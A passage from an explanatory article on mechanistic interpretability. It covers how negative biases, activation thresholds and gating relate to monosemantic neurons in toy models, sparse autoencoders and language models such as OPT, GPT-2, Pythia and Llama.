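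The negative bias keeps the "Christmas" output from firing when only related features are present. It also weakens the response to "Christmas" in an unusual context. In this model the threshold does more than remove random noise, because how easily the "Christmas" feature crosses it depends on which other features are present.

### From outputs to hidden neurons

Each ReLU in these models is an output that was assigned to one feature in advance, so the one-to-one match between outputs and features is part of the design rather than a finding. The compressed values in the middle have no activation function, which leaves no reason to read them individually.

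Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with hidden ReLU neurons. When these neurons had biases, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons above their thresholds and made them behave linearly. The model only had to reproduce its input, and clipping the hidden neurons made that harder. Whether hidden neurons acquire negative biases therefore depends on whether clipping helps with the task.

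### The experiments of Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studies a task in which clipping by hidden neurons does help. The data had 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight active features on average. Their strengths ranged from 0 to 1. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, from which the model had to recover the original strengths. The model had 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear output layer without biases.

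Unlike in the pentagon model, training could not change the feature directions in this model, because the random matrix fixed them. The model also had twice as many neurons as features, so no neuron had to represent more than one feature.

To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, Jermyn and colleagues activated each feature alone at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation. Its score was

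largest activation / sum of all activations

For example, a neuron with activations of 0.8 for one feature, 0.2 for another and 0 for the rest scores 0.8. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, and acknowledged that the exact cutoff was arbitrary.

In the first set of runs, the biases started close to zero and only the learning rate differed. All the models reached the same loss, but their neurons were very different. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for most of the features. At high learning rates, many more neurons fired for a single feature. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

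Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A third group, between these two, had small biases and weights and contributed little to the output. Higher learning rates produced more negative biases on average, as they did in Ahn and colleagues' experiments on training with large step sizes.

The number of monosemantic neurons changed little after the loss levelled off, so Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that models with different numbers of these neurons were separate solutions, with no path of equal loss between them. They could not work out how the most polysemantic models did the task.

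### Starting every bias near −1

If negative biases help produce monosemantic neurons, starting with negative biases should produce more of these neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tested this in a second set of runs by subtracting 1 from every starting bias. At first no neuron fired, so the gradients were zero and training could not begin. To fix this, they applied weight decay only to the biases, which slowly pulled the biases towards zero until neurons started to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution.

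Models trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their losses were similar to those of the earlier models. The exact starting bias did not matter much as long as it was below roughly −√ε, where ε is the probability that a feature is active. For ε = 1/64 this is −0.125, about the size of a typical weighted sum at the start of training. The number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly as the starting bias moved from this threshold toward zero.

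Models that started with negative biases were as monosemantic as the best model trained with an L1 penalty on its activations, and they had a lower loss on the task. The method also worked when some features were much more common than others, and when the model had to output a different random compression of the features instead of the features themselves. A version of it worked with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

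Starting with negative biases made the loss slightly worse in models with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better in models with more than 512, which was the number of features. Jermyn and colleagues suggest, with little confidence, that models become polysemantic because this compensates for having too few neurons.

The models trained from zero bias at low learning rates had 1,024 neurons and were still largely polysemantic, so a shortage of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work on another possible cause. Early in training, several features can happen to line up with the same neuron because of random starting weights, regularisation or noise. Further training then strengthens the overlap, even if there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

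Monosemantic neurons also became scarcer as features became more common. The decline began when each feature was active about 1/32 of the time, or about 16 active features per input. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when each feature was active about 1/4 of the time. At that frequency, an input had about 128 active features but only 64 numbers to describe them.

### What the two kinds of neurons did

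Jermyn and colleagues then examined the highly monosemantic models by separating the neurons with negative biases from those with positive ones.

For features with a single monosemantic neuron, the model produced almost no output below a feature strength of about 0.4. Above that, the output rose in a straight line to just below the correct value. A weak signal for a feature is probably interference from the eight or so features active at a time, so it makes sense to ignore it. Even a strong signal could be interference, which is why the best estimate is slightly low.

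One ReLU can put only one bend in the output, but features with two monosemantic neurons had a second bend at a strength of about 0.8. Their output stayed near zero for weak signals, rose steeply for moderate ones, and then followed the correct value closely. The second neuron therefore did not duplicate the first, and someone who examined it alone might reasonably call it a detector for strong cases of the feature.

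When each feature was active only 1/256 of the time, the first bend moved down to about 0.3 and the second to about 0.6. An input then contained two active features on average instead of eight, so a weak signal was more likely to come from the feature itself than from interference. Rarer features had lower thresholds in these models because the neurons had less interference to filter out.

Each of the models whose biases started near −1 also kept 65 polysemantic neurons with positive biases, one more than its 64 input dimensions. Models with 32 input dimensions had 33 such neurons, and those with 128 had 130. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain the small excess, but they could explain why the number of these neurons was so close to the number of input dimensions.

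Together these neurons added a small amount to each feature's output in proportion to the feature's strength, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16 for most features. This improves the estimate slightly, because a weak signal may be real, so the best guess is a little above zero. The band as a whole acted much like a linear map that copies as much of the 512 features as possible through 64 dimensions. If such a map is a projection, it returns on average 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature, which fits the measured slopes. More than 64 neurons would add almost nothing, since the input has only 64 dimensions.

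The positive biases kept these neurons above their thresholds, so they behaved almost linearly. The outgoing weights made the biases cancel out, so the biases had almost no effect on the output. Each neuron responds to hundreds of unrelated features, but together the neurons compute an almost linear function of their input.

### A harder task

The results were weaker when the model had to compute absolute values. Jermyn and colleagues subtracted one list of feature strengths from another, which gave positive and negative values. They compressed these differences into 64 numbers and trained models with 2,048 neurons to output the absolute value of each difference. Because some neurons responded to negative values, the score now added a neuron's responses to the positive and negative versions of each feature.

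Starting the biases near −1 was no longer enough, and several models remained largely polysemantic. A higher learning rate or slower bias decay produced more monosemantic neurons, probably because this task takes longer to learn. If the decay is too fast, the biases return towards zero before the neurons have specialised.

More monosemantic models also had lower losses on this task, whereas on the first task models with very different neurons had performed equally well. The method depends on matching the decay to the speed of learning, which Jermyn and colleagues describe as fragile. They suggest a penalty that pulls biases towards a negative value throughout training, and report that it looked promising in early tests.

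### Does a negative bias indicate a single-feature neuron?

Jermyn and colleagues got more monosemantic neurons when they started the biases near −1. This is stronger evidence than the pattern in the finished models, because it shows that negative biases help produce monosemantic neurons in these models, not just that the two occur together.

Part of the connection between negative biases and single-feature neurons follows from the geometry and the scoring method. In 64 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.125, and the overlap is positive half the time. If a neuron's weights point exactly along one feature's direction and its bias is zero, it outputs 1 for that feature but also fires for about half of the other 511. Those activations add up to about 25, so the neuron's score is only about 0.04. The largest of the 511 overlaps is usually just under 0.4,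 so a bias of −0.4 raises the score to nearly 1 without any change to the weights.

Better weights would not remove the need for a bias. With 512 random directions in 64 dimensions, a boundary through the origin almost never separates one direction from all the others. In this experiment, a neuron could hardly score above 0.999 without a negative bias.

The score also tests only one feature at a time. A neuron that scores 1 may still fire falsely when several other features are active, as happens with feature 2 in the pentagon. Ordinary inputs in this experiment had eight active features on average.

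Other networks do not have these constraints. A neuron that receives features A and B as separate inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −0.5, fires for either one, so it is polysemantic, with a score of 0.5, despite its negative bias. A neuron whose only nonzero weight is on A is monosemantic even with a bias of zero.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten features, five hidden ReLU neurons and no hidden biases. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. When they were active about 8% of the time or less, every neuron was polysemantic. The neurons could be monosemantic without thresholds above zero because the model could ignore five of the features and received each feature as a separate input instead of receiving random mixtures of features.

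A neuron with a strongly negative bias can also be nearly inactive. In the runs where biases started near −1, Jermyn and colleagues found that the highest learning rate produced neurons with large negative biases that rarely fired, even when several features were active. Comparing raw biases is also unreliable, because rescaling a neuron's weights changes its bias but not its behaviour.

The model had to output the known features, so giving each feature its own neuron was a natural solution. A language model predicts text, and nobody has a list of its features. *Engineering Monosemanticity* shows how a negative bias can help a neuron specialise, but a negative bias in another network is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has specialised.

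Researchers also disagree about whether models should be trained to be monosemantic. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved a model's performance and another in which greater monosemanticity was associated with greater capacity. It concludes that the question is unsettled.

### Choosing biases by their firing rates

Researchers can try to make the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) monosemantic instead of changing how the model trains. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) do this by choosing a target firing rate for each unit and adjusting its bias until the unit fires at that rate.

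Their method trains the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, without an L1 penalty, and leaves the biases out of the gradient updates. Every 50 steps, it checks how often each unit has fired recently. If a unit fires too often, the method lowers its bias by a small fraction of the unit's largest recent pre-activation. If a unit almost never fires, the method raises its bias by a small fraction of the average of those maxima across similar units, which can revive a dead unit. The biases always stay between −1 and 0.

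Common features such as "cat" and rare ones such as "marmoset" need different target rates, so the full method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the units into groups with different targets. The main experiments used ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. A few units fired more often than 10% because their biases could not fall below −1.

Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar idea on the hidden neurons of their own models. Adjusting each neuron's bias according to how often it fired worked no better than simple bias decay, so the benefits reported for SAEs may not carry over to neurons that have to perform a task.

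### When the method recovers the true features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature when each input is a sum of a few features from a large collection and the feature directions are random. In this version, all units have the same fixed bias, and the weighted sums have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the firing rate is Φ(b), as in the bell-curve formula.

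If the bias is too close to zero, a unit fires on too many inputs that lack its feature, and those inputs obscure the feature's direction. If the bias is too negative, the unit misses too many inputs that contain the feature. With n features in d dimensions, the firing rate must be well above 1/n and well below both d/n and a second limit that depends on how the features vary in strength.

For example, suppose there are 65,536 features, three of them are active in each input at equal strength, and d is larger than about 40. The range of firing rates then runs from about 0.0015% to 0.06%, which corresponds to biases from about −4.2 to −3.2. These figures show only the rough scale, because the theorem ignores constant factors. As a rule of thumb, the units most likely to learn a feature present in a fraction f of inputs are those with a target rate above f and below about √f. For a feature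 in one of every 10,000 inputs, that means a target between 0.01% and 1%.

The theorem also requires that features rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature must be well below 1/√n. In a simulation with 256 features, this limit was 1/16, or about 6%, and recovery fell sharply near it. Real features often break this condition. For example, many texts that mention Christmas also mention presents.

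The theorem also requires about a million units per feature when the firing rate is 1% and each input contains three equally strong features. The simulations that Chen, Sheen and colleagues compare with it used at most three per feature. The proof treats units as learning independently, but in practice, once one unit has learned a feature, the reconstruction includes that feature, so the remaining error no longer pushes other units towards it.

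The simulations also tested groups with different targets. When half the features were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest, a single target missed many of the rarer ones. Separate groups still recovered a good share of the rarer features even when these were less than 0.1 times as common. Groups gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

### Tests on a language model

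Chen, Sheen and colleagues used Group Bias Adaptation to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of three MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The SAEs had about 66,000 units with JumpReLU activations. For a given number of active units, they reconstructed the outputs about as well as SAEs trained with TopK and better than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The results changed little with the number of groups, provided there were at least about ten and the highest target firing frequency was high enough. Reconstruction was worse when the highest target was only 5%.

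They could not check whether the SAEs had recovered the true features, because nobody knows what those are in Qwen. Instead, they trained each SAE three times from different random starts and measured how many units had a close match in both other runs. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty was more consistent than either in three of four comparisons. Consistency is also indirect evidence of recovery, because all three runs might combine two features in one unit if those features usually occur together.

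Dorrell describes two other recent theorems on feature recovery that also rely on strong assumptions. Tang and colleagues (2025) showed that when features are rare enough, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the SAE's loss. Cui and colleagues (2026) proved recovery for extremely rare features whose directions have no positive overlaps. Positive overlaps can be avoided for at most twice as many features as there are dimensions, which is why the fifth feature in the pentagon needed a negative bias.

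Dorrell's own results do not assume that the data come from a list of true features. In an optimal dictionary for the L1 objective, no unit can be active only when another unit is active. The dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a unit that is active only for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. A larger SAE tends to split the general unit into several specific ones, whether or not the language model represents the general concept. Whether a unit appears to stand for one feature or several therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

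## Thresholds in trained language models

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have studied thresholds mostly by counting how often neurons fire and looking for patterns in weights and biases. OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, is the simplest case because its neurons have both ReLU and biases.

### Dead neurons in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens and recorded which MLP neurons ever fired. The text included Wikipedia articles, code, math problems, legal documents, medical abstracts and Reddit comments.

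In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. These dead neurons were in the first half of the network, while essentially every neuron in the second half fired at least occasionally. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

Some of these neurons may fire only on rare inputs. If a neuron fires at random on one token in 100 million, there is an 82% chance that it never fires in a sample of 20 million tokens. For a neuron that fires on one token in 5 million, the chance is 2%.

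Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mainly process words and short phrases. There are few enough of these for a large model to give many of them their own neurons and have neurons left over. Later layers represent more meanings than they have neurons, so they need all of them. The dead neurons may also have died during training, although that alone would not explain why they are all in the first half of the model. The study recorded only whether neurons fired, so it cannot show whether the dead ones have unusually negative biases.

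The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models apply it before. This is a single model, but it suggests that firing rates can depend on design choices that seem unrelated to the neurons.

### Neurons for single tokens and positions

Many of the working neurons in the first half of OPT fired for only a few tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens caused at least 95% of its firings and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. Such a neuron's threshold is higher than the weighted sums that almost all other tokens produce.

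The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, so together they covered over 10,000. More than 80% of the detectors also pushed the model's prediction away from the token that activated them. For example, the "weather" neuron made "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" less likely.

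These counts exclude the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because it caused most of the firings of many neurons. Including it would yield far fewer clean token detectors.

Other neurons fired depending on a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it was. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular, staggered intervals that together covered all 2,048 positions. OPT adds a position signal to every token's list of numbers, which could push these neurons' inputs above their thresholds. But a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without this signal also developed position neurons, although none of them switched on and off repeatedly. Neither did any in the larger OPT models.

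### Biases and weights in Pythia and GPT-2

Two other studies looked at the biases themselves, in models that use GELU instead of ReLU. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its incoming weight vector. Early layers stood out for combining long weight vectors with negative biases, which Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

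Their argument extends the pentagon example to more features. Place n features evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and suppose that exactly one is active at a time, always at full strength. If L is the squared length of each feature's direction, the model recovers every feature exactly when

L(1 − cos(360°/n)) = 1 and b = −L cos(360°/n)

Five features give the same solution as before. With more features, the weights get longer and the bias more negative:

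| Features | Length of weights | Bias | Threshold as a share of the correct feature's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | 81% |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.4 | 95% |

With 20 features, each feature's neighbours produce 95% of the weighted sum that the feature itself produces, so the threshold has to fall in the narrow gap between the two sums. The threshold can separate a feature from its neighbours only if features do not occur together. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is realistic for early layers, which combine tokens into phrases, because a token cannot complete both "social security" and "prime factors".

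The paper acknowledges that its construction has one output for every feature, so it does not directly show superposition among neurons, and that something else could explain the pattern in the weights. The paper's measure also depends on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary for a ReLU neuron. GELU neurons cannot be rescaled as freely, but larger weights, rather than more selective neurons, could still explain part of the difference between layers.

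Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. Using 100 million tokens, they looked for neurons whose activations closely matched those of some neuron in every other copy. As a baseline, they measured how well random mixtures of neurons matched. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded the baseline by enough to count as universal.

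Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons typically had longer weight vectors, more negative biases and fewer positive activations. Their pre-activations were usually negative but occasionally very positive. This pattern shows up as high skew, meaning a lopsided distribution, and high kurtosis, meaning heavy tails. Most other neurons had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a bell curve. In the earlier example, where a feature is present in 1% of inputs and adds 10 to the weighted sum, the skew is about 3.5 and the kurtosis about 27.

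Gurnee and colleagues noted that monosemantic neurons should have negative biases, as the universal neurons they found tend to. Many of these universal neurons did have clear interpretations, such as responding to a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. This links negative biases to readable neurons in a real language model, but the evidence is correlational. They selected neurons for being universal, not for having negative biases, and did not change any biases to test the effect.

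The result is less encouraging for the other 99% or so of neurons. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve, no gap separates the inputs that activate it from those that do not. Its activation changes sign in the middle of a continuous range, and inputs on either side of that point may be very similar.

Some neurons had positive activations on nearly every token. Almost all of these had outgoing weights that pointed nearly opposite to their incoming weights, so they subtract part of their input. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not fully understand this.

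### Smooth activation functions

OPT, Pythia and GPT-2 all date from 2023 or earlier. Most current language models use GELU or SiLU, usually with a gate. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z. SiLU outputs z/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
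| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

As the pre-activation decreases from zero, GELU and SiLU dip below zero and then return towards it. GELU reaches its lowest value, −0.17, at a pre-activation of about −0.75, and SiLU reaches −0.28 at about −1.28. A neuron with either function has no exact threshold. Its activation changes sign when the weighted sum equals −b, but a sum slightly below −b also has an effect. A negative activation alone also doesn't identify the pre-activation, since SiLU gives −0.14 at both −3 and −0.34.

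A search for neurons that always output zero would therefore find almost none in these models. A neuron can still be useless if its incoming weights are close to zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a large fraction of the neurons in its models had incoming weight vectors less than a thousandth of the average length, and calls these neurons dead. In OPT, by contrast, dead neurons may have large weights but never reach their thresholds.

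### Gated neurons

The most common MLP layer in current language models is SwiGLU, which according to *Prox* (2026) is used in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each neuron in a SwiGLU layer has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and usually no bias:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The first factor is the gate signal. The second is an ordinary weighted sum. Their signs can combine in four ways:

| Gate sum g·x | Gate signal | Second sum u·x | Activation |
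|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −4 | −11.4 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 4 | −1.1 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −4 | 1.1 |

When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the second sum. The inputs that make it strongly positive may have little in common with those that make it strongly negative. An ordinary GELU neuron's activation never falls below −0.17, so it cannot be strongly negative.

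The last row shows a double-negative activation, in which a slightly negative gate signal and a negative second sum multiply to a positive number. The activation is small here, but the second sum has no limit. If it were −40, the activation would be 10.8, nearly as large as in the first row. The inputs with the highest activations could then include two groups that activate the neuron for opposite reasons. Recording the gate sum as well as the activation would separate the two groups.

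The double negatives occur only because SiLU outputs small negative values for negative inputs. With a ReLU gate, the activations in the last two rows would be zero, but the first two rows would still give two poles.

Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of u and of the neuron's outgoing weights swaps the poles without changing the network's output. The size of u is also arbitrary, because doubling u and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Making either change with the gate weights instead of u would alter the output, because SiLU is nonlinear and treats positive and negative values differently.

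Without biases, the gate sum and the second sum each change sign at a boundary through the origin. The two boundaries divide the input space into four wedges, one for each row of the table. Doubling an input keeps it in the same wedge. When the gate sum is large and positive, doubling the input also roughly quadruples the activation, because both factors roughly double.

### How many activations current models need

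Activations in current models are almost never exactly zero, so researchers measure sparsity by setting small activations to zero and checking whether the model still works. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, ignored signs and kept the largest activations in each layer until they made up a chosen share of the total. For example, if the activations are 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, their absolute values add up to 10, and the first three make up 90% of that. The other three are set to zero, so sparsity is 50%.

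They then found the highest sparsity at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy on nine tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge. They did this separately for the neurons' activations and for the gate signals alone:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Gate signals set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% |
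| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% |

Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow instructions tolerated 84%. The limit also varied considerably between tests, so a single percentage can't describe how much sparsity a model tolerates.

The method is applied separately to each token, so a neuron it sets to zero on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The number of neurons set to zero is therefore not a count of dead neurons.

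Zeroing the weakest gate signals does more harm than zeroing the weakest activations. This gap between the columns suggests that the gate does not work like a ReLU threshold. The gate alone does not determine which neurons matter, because a weak gate signal can still produce a large activation when the second sum is large.

A newer paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports a higher figure. It found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The paper used a different measure of damage, so its result is not directly comparable with the table.

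### Staying quiet without a bias

A gate without a bias can still be closed on nearly every token, because the average input can act as a bias. Suppose a model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Many current models use RMSNorm, a simpler form of LayerNorm that divides the vector by its root mean square and adds no shift. If RMSNorm's learned scale is 1, every normalized vector has a Euclidean length of √4096 = 64.

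Suppose also that every token's list has a component of 16 in the same direction c, where c has length 1. In any other direction, the lists vary around zero with a spread of about 1. Now take a neuron with gate weights

g = −0.25c + v

where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to c. Its gate sum is −0.25 × 16 + v·x, or −4 + v·x. The neuron has no bias term, but it behaves as if it had a gate bias of −4. If v·x follows a bell curve, the gate sum is positive on only about 0.003% of tokens.

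On a typical token, the gate signal is SiLU(−4), or −0.07. Multiplying it by a second sum of 2 gives an activation of −0.14. If a feature adds 8 to v·x, the gate sum rises to 4 and the activation to 7.9, about 55 times as large in magnitude. If the lists had no shared component along c, the gate sum would be positive on half of all tokens.

RMSNorm helps keep this hidden bias steady, because scaling up every number in a token's list by the same factor doesn't change the normalised list. The bias can still vary between tokens. If the other numbers in a token's list are large enough to reduce the shared component from 16 to 8 after normalisation, the hidden bias is only −2 and the gate sum is positive about 2.3% of the time.

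Neurons that are active on most inputs could help create a shared component. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identify 17 "always on" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each among the five most influential neurons in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. These neurons do not necessarily act as biases, because a neuron can be influential on many prompts even if its activation varies between them.

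### Very large activations as biases

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu concluded that a few enormous values act as built-in biases. These values appear in the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. They occur at fixed places in the list and on only a few tokens, often the first one, and they stay nearly the same whatever the text. Setting them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but replacing them with their average values did almost no harm.

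These values affect the MLP neurons that take the list as input, though they are not MLP activations themselves. If one number in a list of 4,096 is 1,000 and the others are mostly around 1 in size, RMSNorm scales the large number to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. A neuron's weighted sum on this token then depends almost entirely on its weight for the large number, so the sum hardly changes from one text to the next. This may be one reason why the first token needs separate treatment in counts of how often neurons fire.

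The large values draw other tokens' attention towards the tokens that carry them. Those tokens contribute nearly the same numbers every time, so the attention layer's output gains an almost constant term, which can reach the MLP neurons in later layers as part of their average input.

The constant term may also be close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2, what an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) copies from the first token is the same for every prompt. For the median head in the medium-sized model, it was about 19 times smaller than what the head copies from other tokens. A head that attends only to the first token therefore adds very little, and the model may use this to switch the head off. The study also found MLP neurons that increase a head's attention to the first token and so weaken its output. One neuron's activation can therefore help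 determine whether a later component is active.

Very large values also complicate measurements of sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in a few layers, particularly among the gate signals of the largest Gemma model they tested, and attributed it to massive activations. When one value makes up most of the total, a rule that keeps a fixed share of the total discards nearly everything else. They warned that thresholds chosen on such data may fail on unfamiliar text, but did not investigate further.

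### What the negative side does

Many methods for studying neurons still treat a neuron as inactive when its pre-activation is negative, as it would be with ReLU. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption is safe in models with smooth activation functions.

They focused on neurons whose pre-activations look least like a bell curve. For each neuron, they recorded the pre-activations (the gate sum in gated layers) on Wikipedia text and rescaled them to mean 0 and spread 1. They then measured the Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is roughly how far the values would have to move on average to match it. They call the neurons with the largest distances, about 1% of each layer, Wasserstein neurons. These neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs.

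The unusual part of these distributions was on the positive side in an OPT model, which uses ReLU, and on the negative side in a Pythia model of similar size, which uses GELU. This makes sense because GELU keeps some of the differences between negative values that ReLU discards.

Kong and colleagues studied one neuron in an early layer of Pythia 1.4B. They took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most strongly relative to how similar the inputs were. Most of these pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, the neuron's pre-activation was negative for both tokens.

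They then set the negative pre-activations of the Wasserstein neurons to zero, leaving the positive ones unchanged, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all use SwiGLU. Because SiLU(0) is 0, this removes every activation with a negative gate sum, including the double negatives.

Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in Llama and Mistral. Doubling Qwen's perplexity took 5%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. Kong and colleagues had to change between 20% and 50% of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions to match the damage from changing 1% of Wasserstein neurons.

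They also tested grammar with two large sets of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. Accuracy dropped sharply when they made the same change to 1% of Wasserstein neurons, though less in Qwen than in the other two models. It stayed largely the same when they changed random neurons instead, or enough bell-shaped neurons to produce the same perplexity.

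In Llama, the extra errors fell mainly on punctuation and words such as "the" and "is", rather than on nouns, verbs or adjectives. Early layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four increased errors by 20% on sentences that test where words like "any" and "ever" can appear. Layers also tended to be more sensitive when their Wasserstein neurons more often separated two inputs by giving both negative gate sums, although in Llama one of the two sums was more often positive.

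The comparison with bell-shaped neurons shows that the loss of grammar was not just a side effect of a worse model. But replacing negative values with zero both removes the differences between them and raises the neuron's average gate signal, which later layers may rely on as a kind of bias. Replacing the negative values with their average would remove only the differences, and would show how much of the damage comes from each effect.

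Ignoring negative values did little harm for most neurons, but it mattered more for others. Someone studying a single neuron cannot tell from its positive activations which kind it is.

Kong and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain why models often get worse when ReLU replaces their smooth activation function. *Stochastic activations* describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that switched from SiLU to ReLU for a final stage of training. About 80% of its gate signals became exactly zero, but it did not perform competitively. Models that had alternated randomly between the two functions earlier in training could use ReLU afterwards and still perform well. This suggests that a language model can learn to do without negative values, but that removing them hurts performance once it depends on them.

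## How the observer's cut-off changes the reading

Two observers who choose different cut-offs can give the same neuron different labels.

### One neuron at three cut-offs

Suppose a ReLU neuron in a language model fires on 2,000 of a million tokens. This invented table sorts the tokens by the neuron's activation and by the topic of the surrounding text:

| Activation | Tokens | Cooking | Chemistry | Anything else |
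|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 190 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Above 0 but below 4 | 1,800 | 190 | 120 | 1,490 |
| 0 | 998,000 | 200 | 300 | 997,500 |

The ten strongest activations all come from text about cooking, so an observer who reads only those will label the neuron "cooking". Activations between 4 and 8 come from text about cooking or chemistry. Below 4, most come from text about unrelated topics, such as football and tax law, or from song lyrics.

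We can test the label by treating the neuron as a detector of cooking text. Its precision is the share of active tokens that come from cooking text, and its recall is the share of the 500 cooking tokens that count as active.

| Cut-off | Tokens counted as active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 100% | 2% |
| 4 | 200 | 55% | 22% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 15% | 60% |

Widening the label to "cooking or chemistry" raises the precision from 55% to 95% at a cut-off of 4, but only from 15% to 25% at a cut-off of 0. The weak firings still carry information, because cooking makes up 15% of the tokens that activate the neuron but only 0.05% of all tokens, a 300-fold difference.

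Counting tokens also gives an activation of 0.1 the same weight as an activation of 9, although the 0.1 sends a much smaller signal to the next layer. If the average activations in the three bands are 9, 5 and 0.5, cooking accounts for 35% of the neuron's total activation, chemistry for 24% and everything else for 41%. The top ten examples account for less than 5%.

### Top examples and the BERT illusion

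Reading only the strongest examples is quick, but it misses the weaker ones, and which examples are strongest depends on the text the observer searches.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched four collections of sentences for the ones that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

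Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the source of the text. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections.

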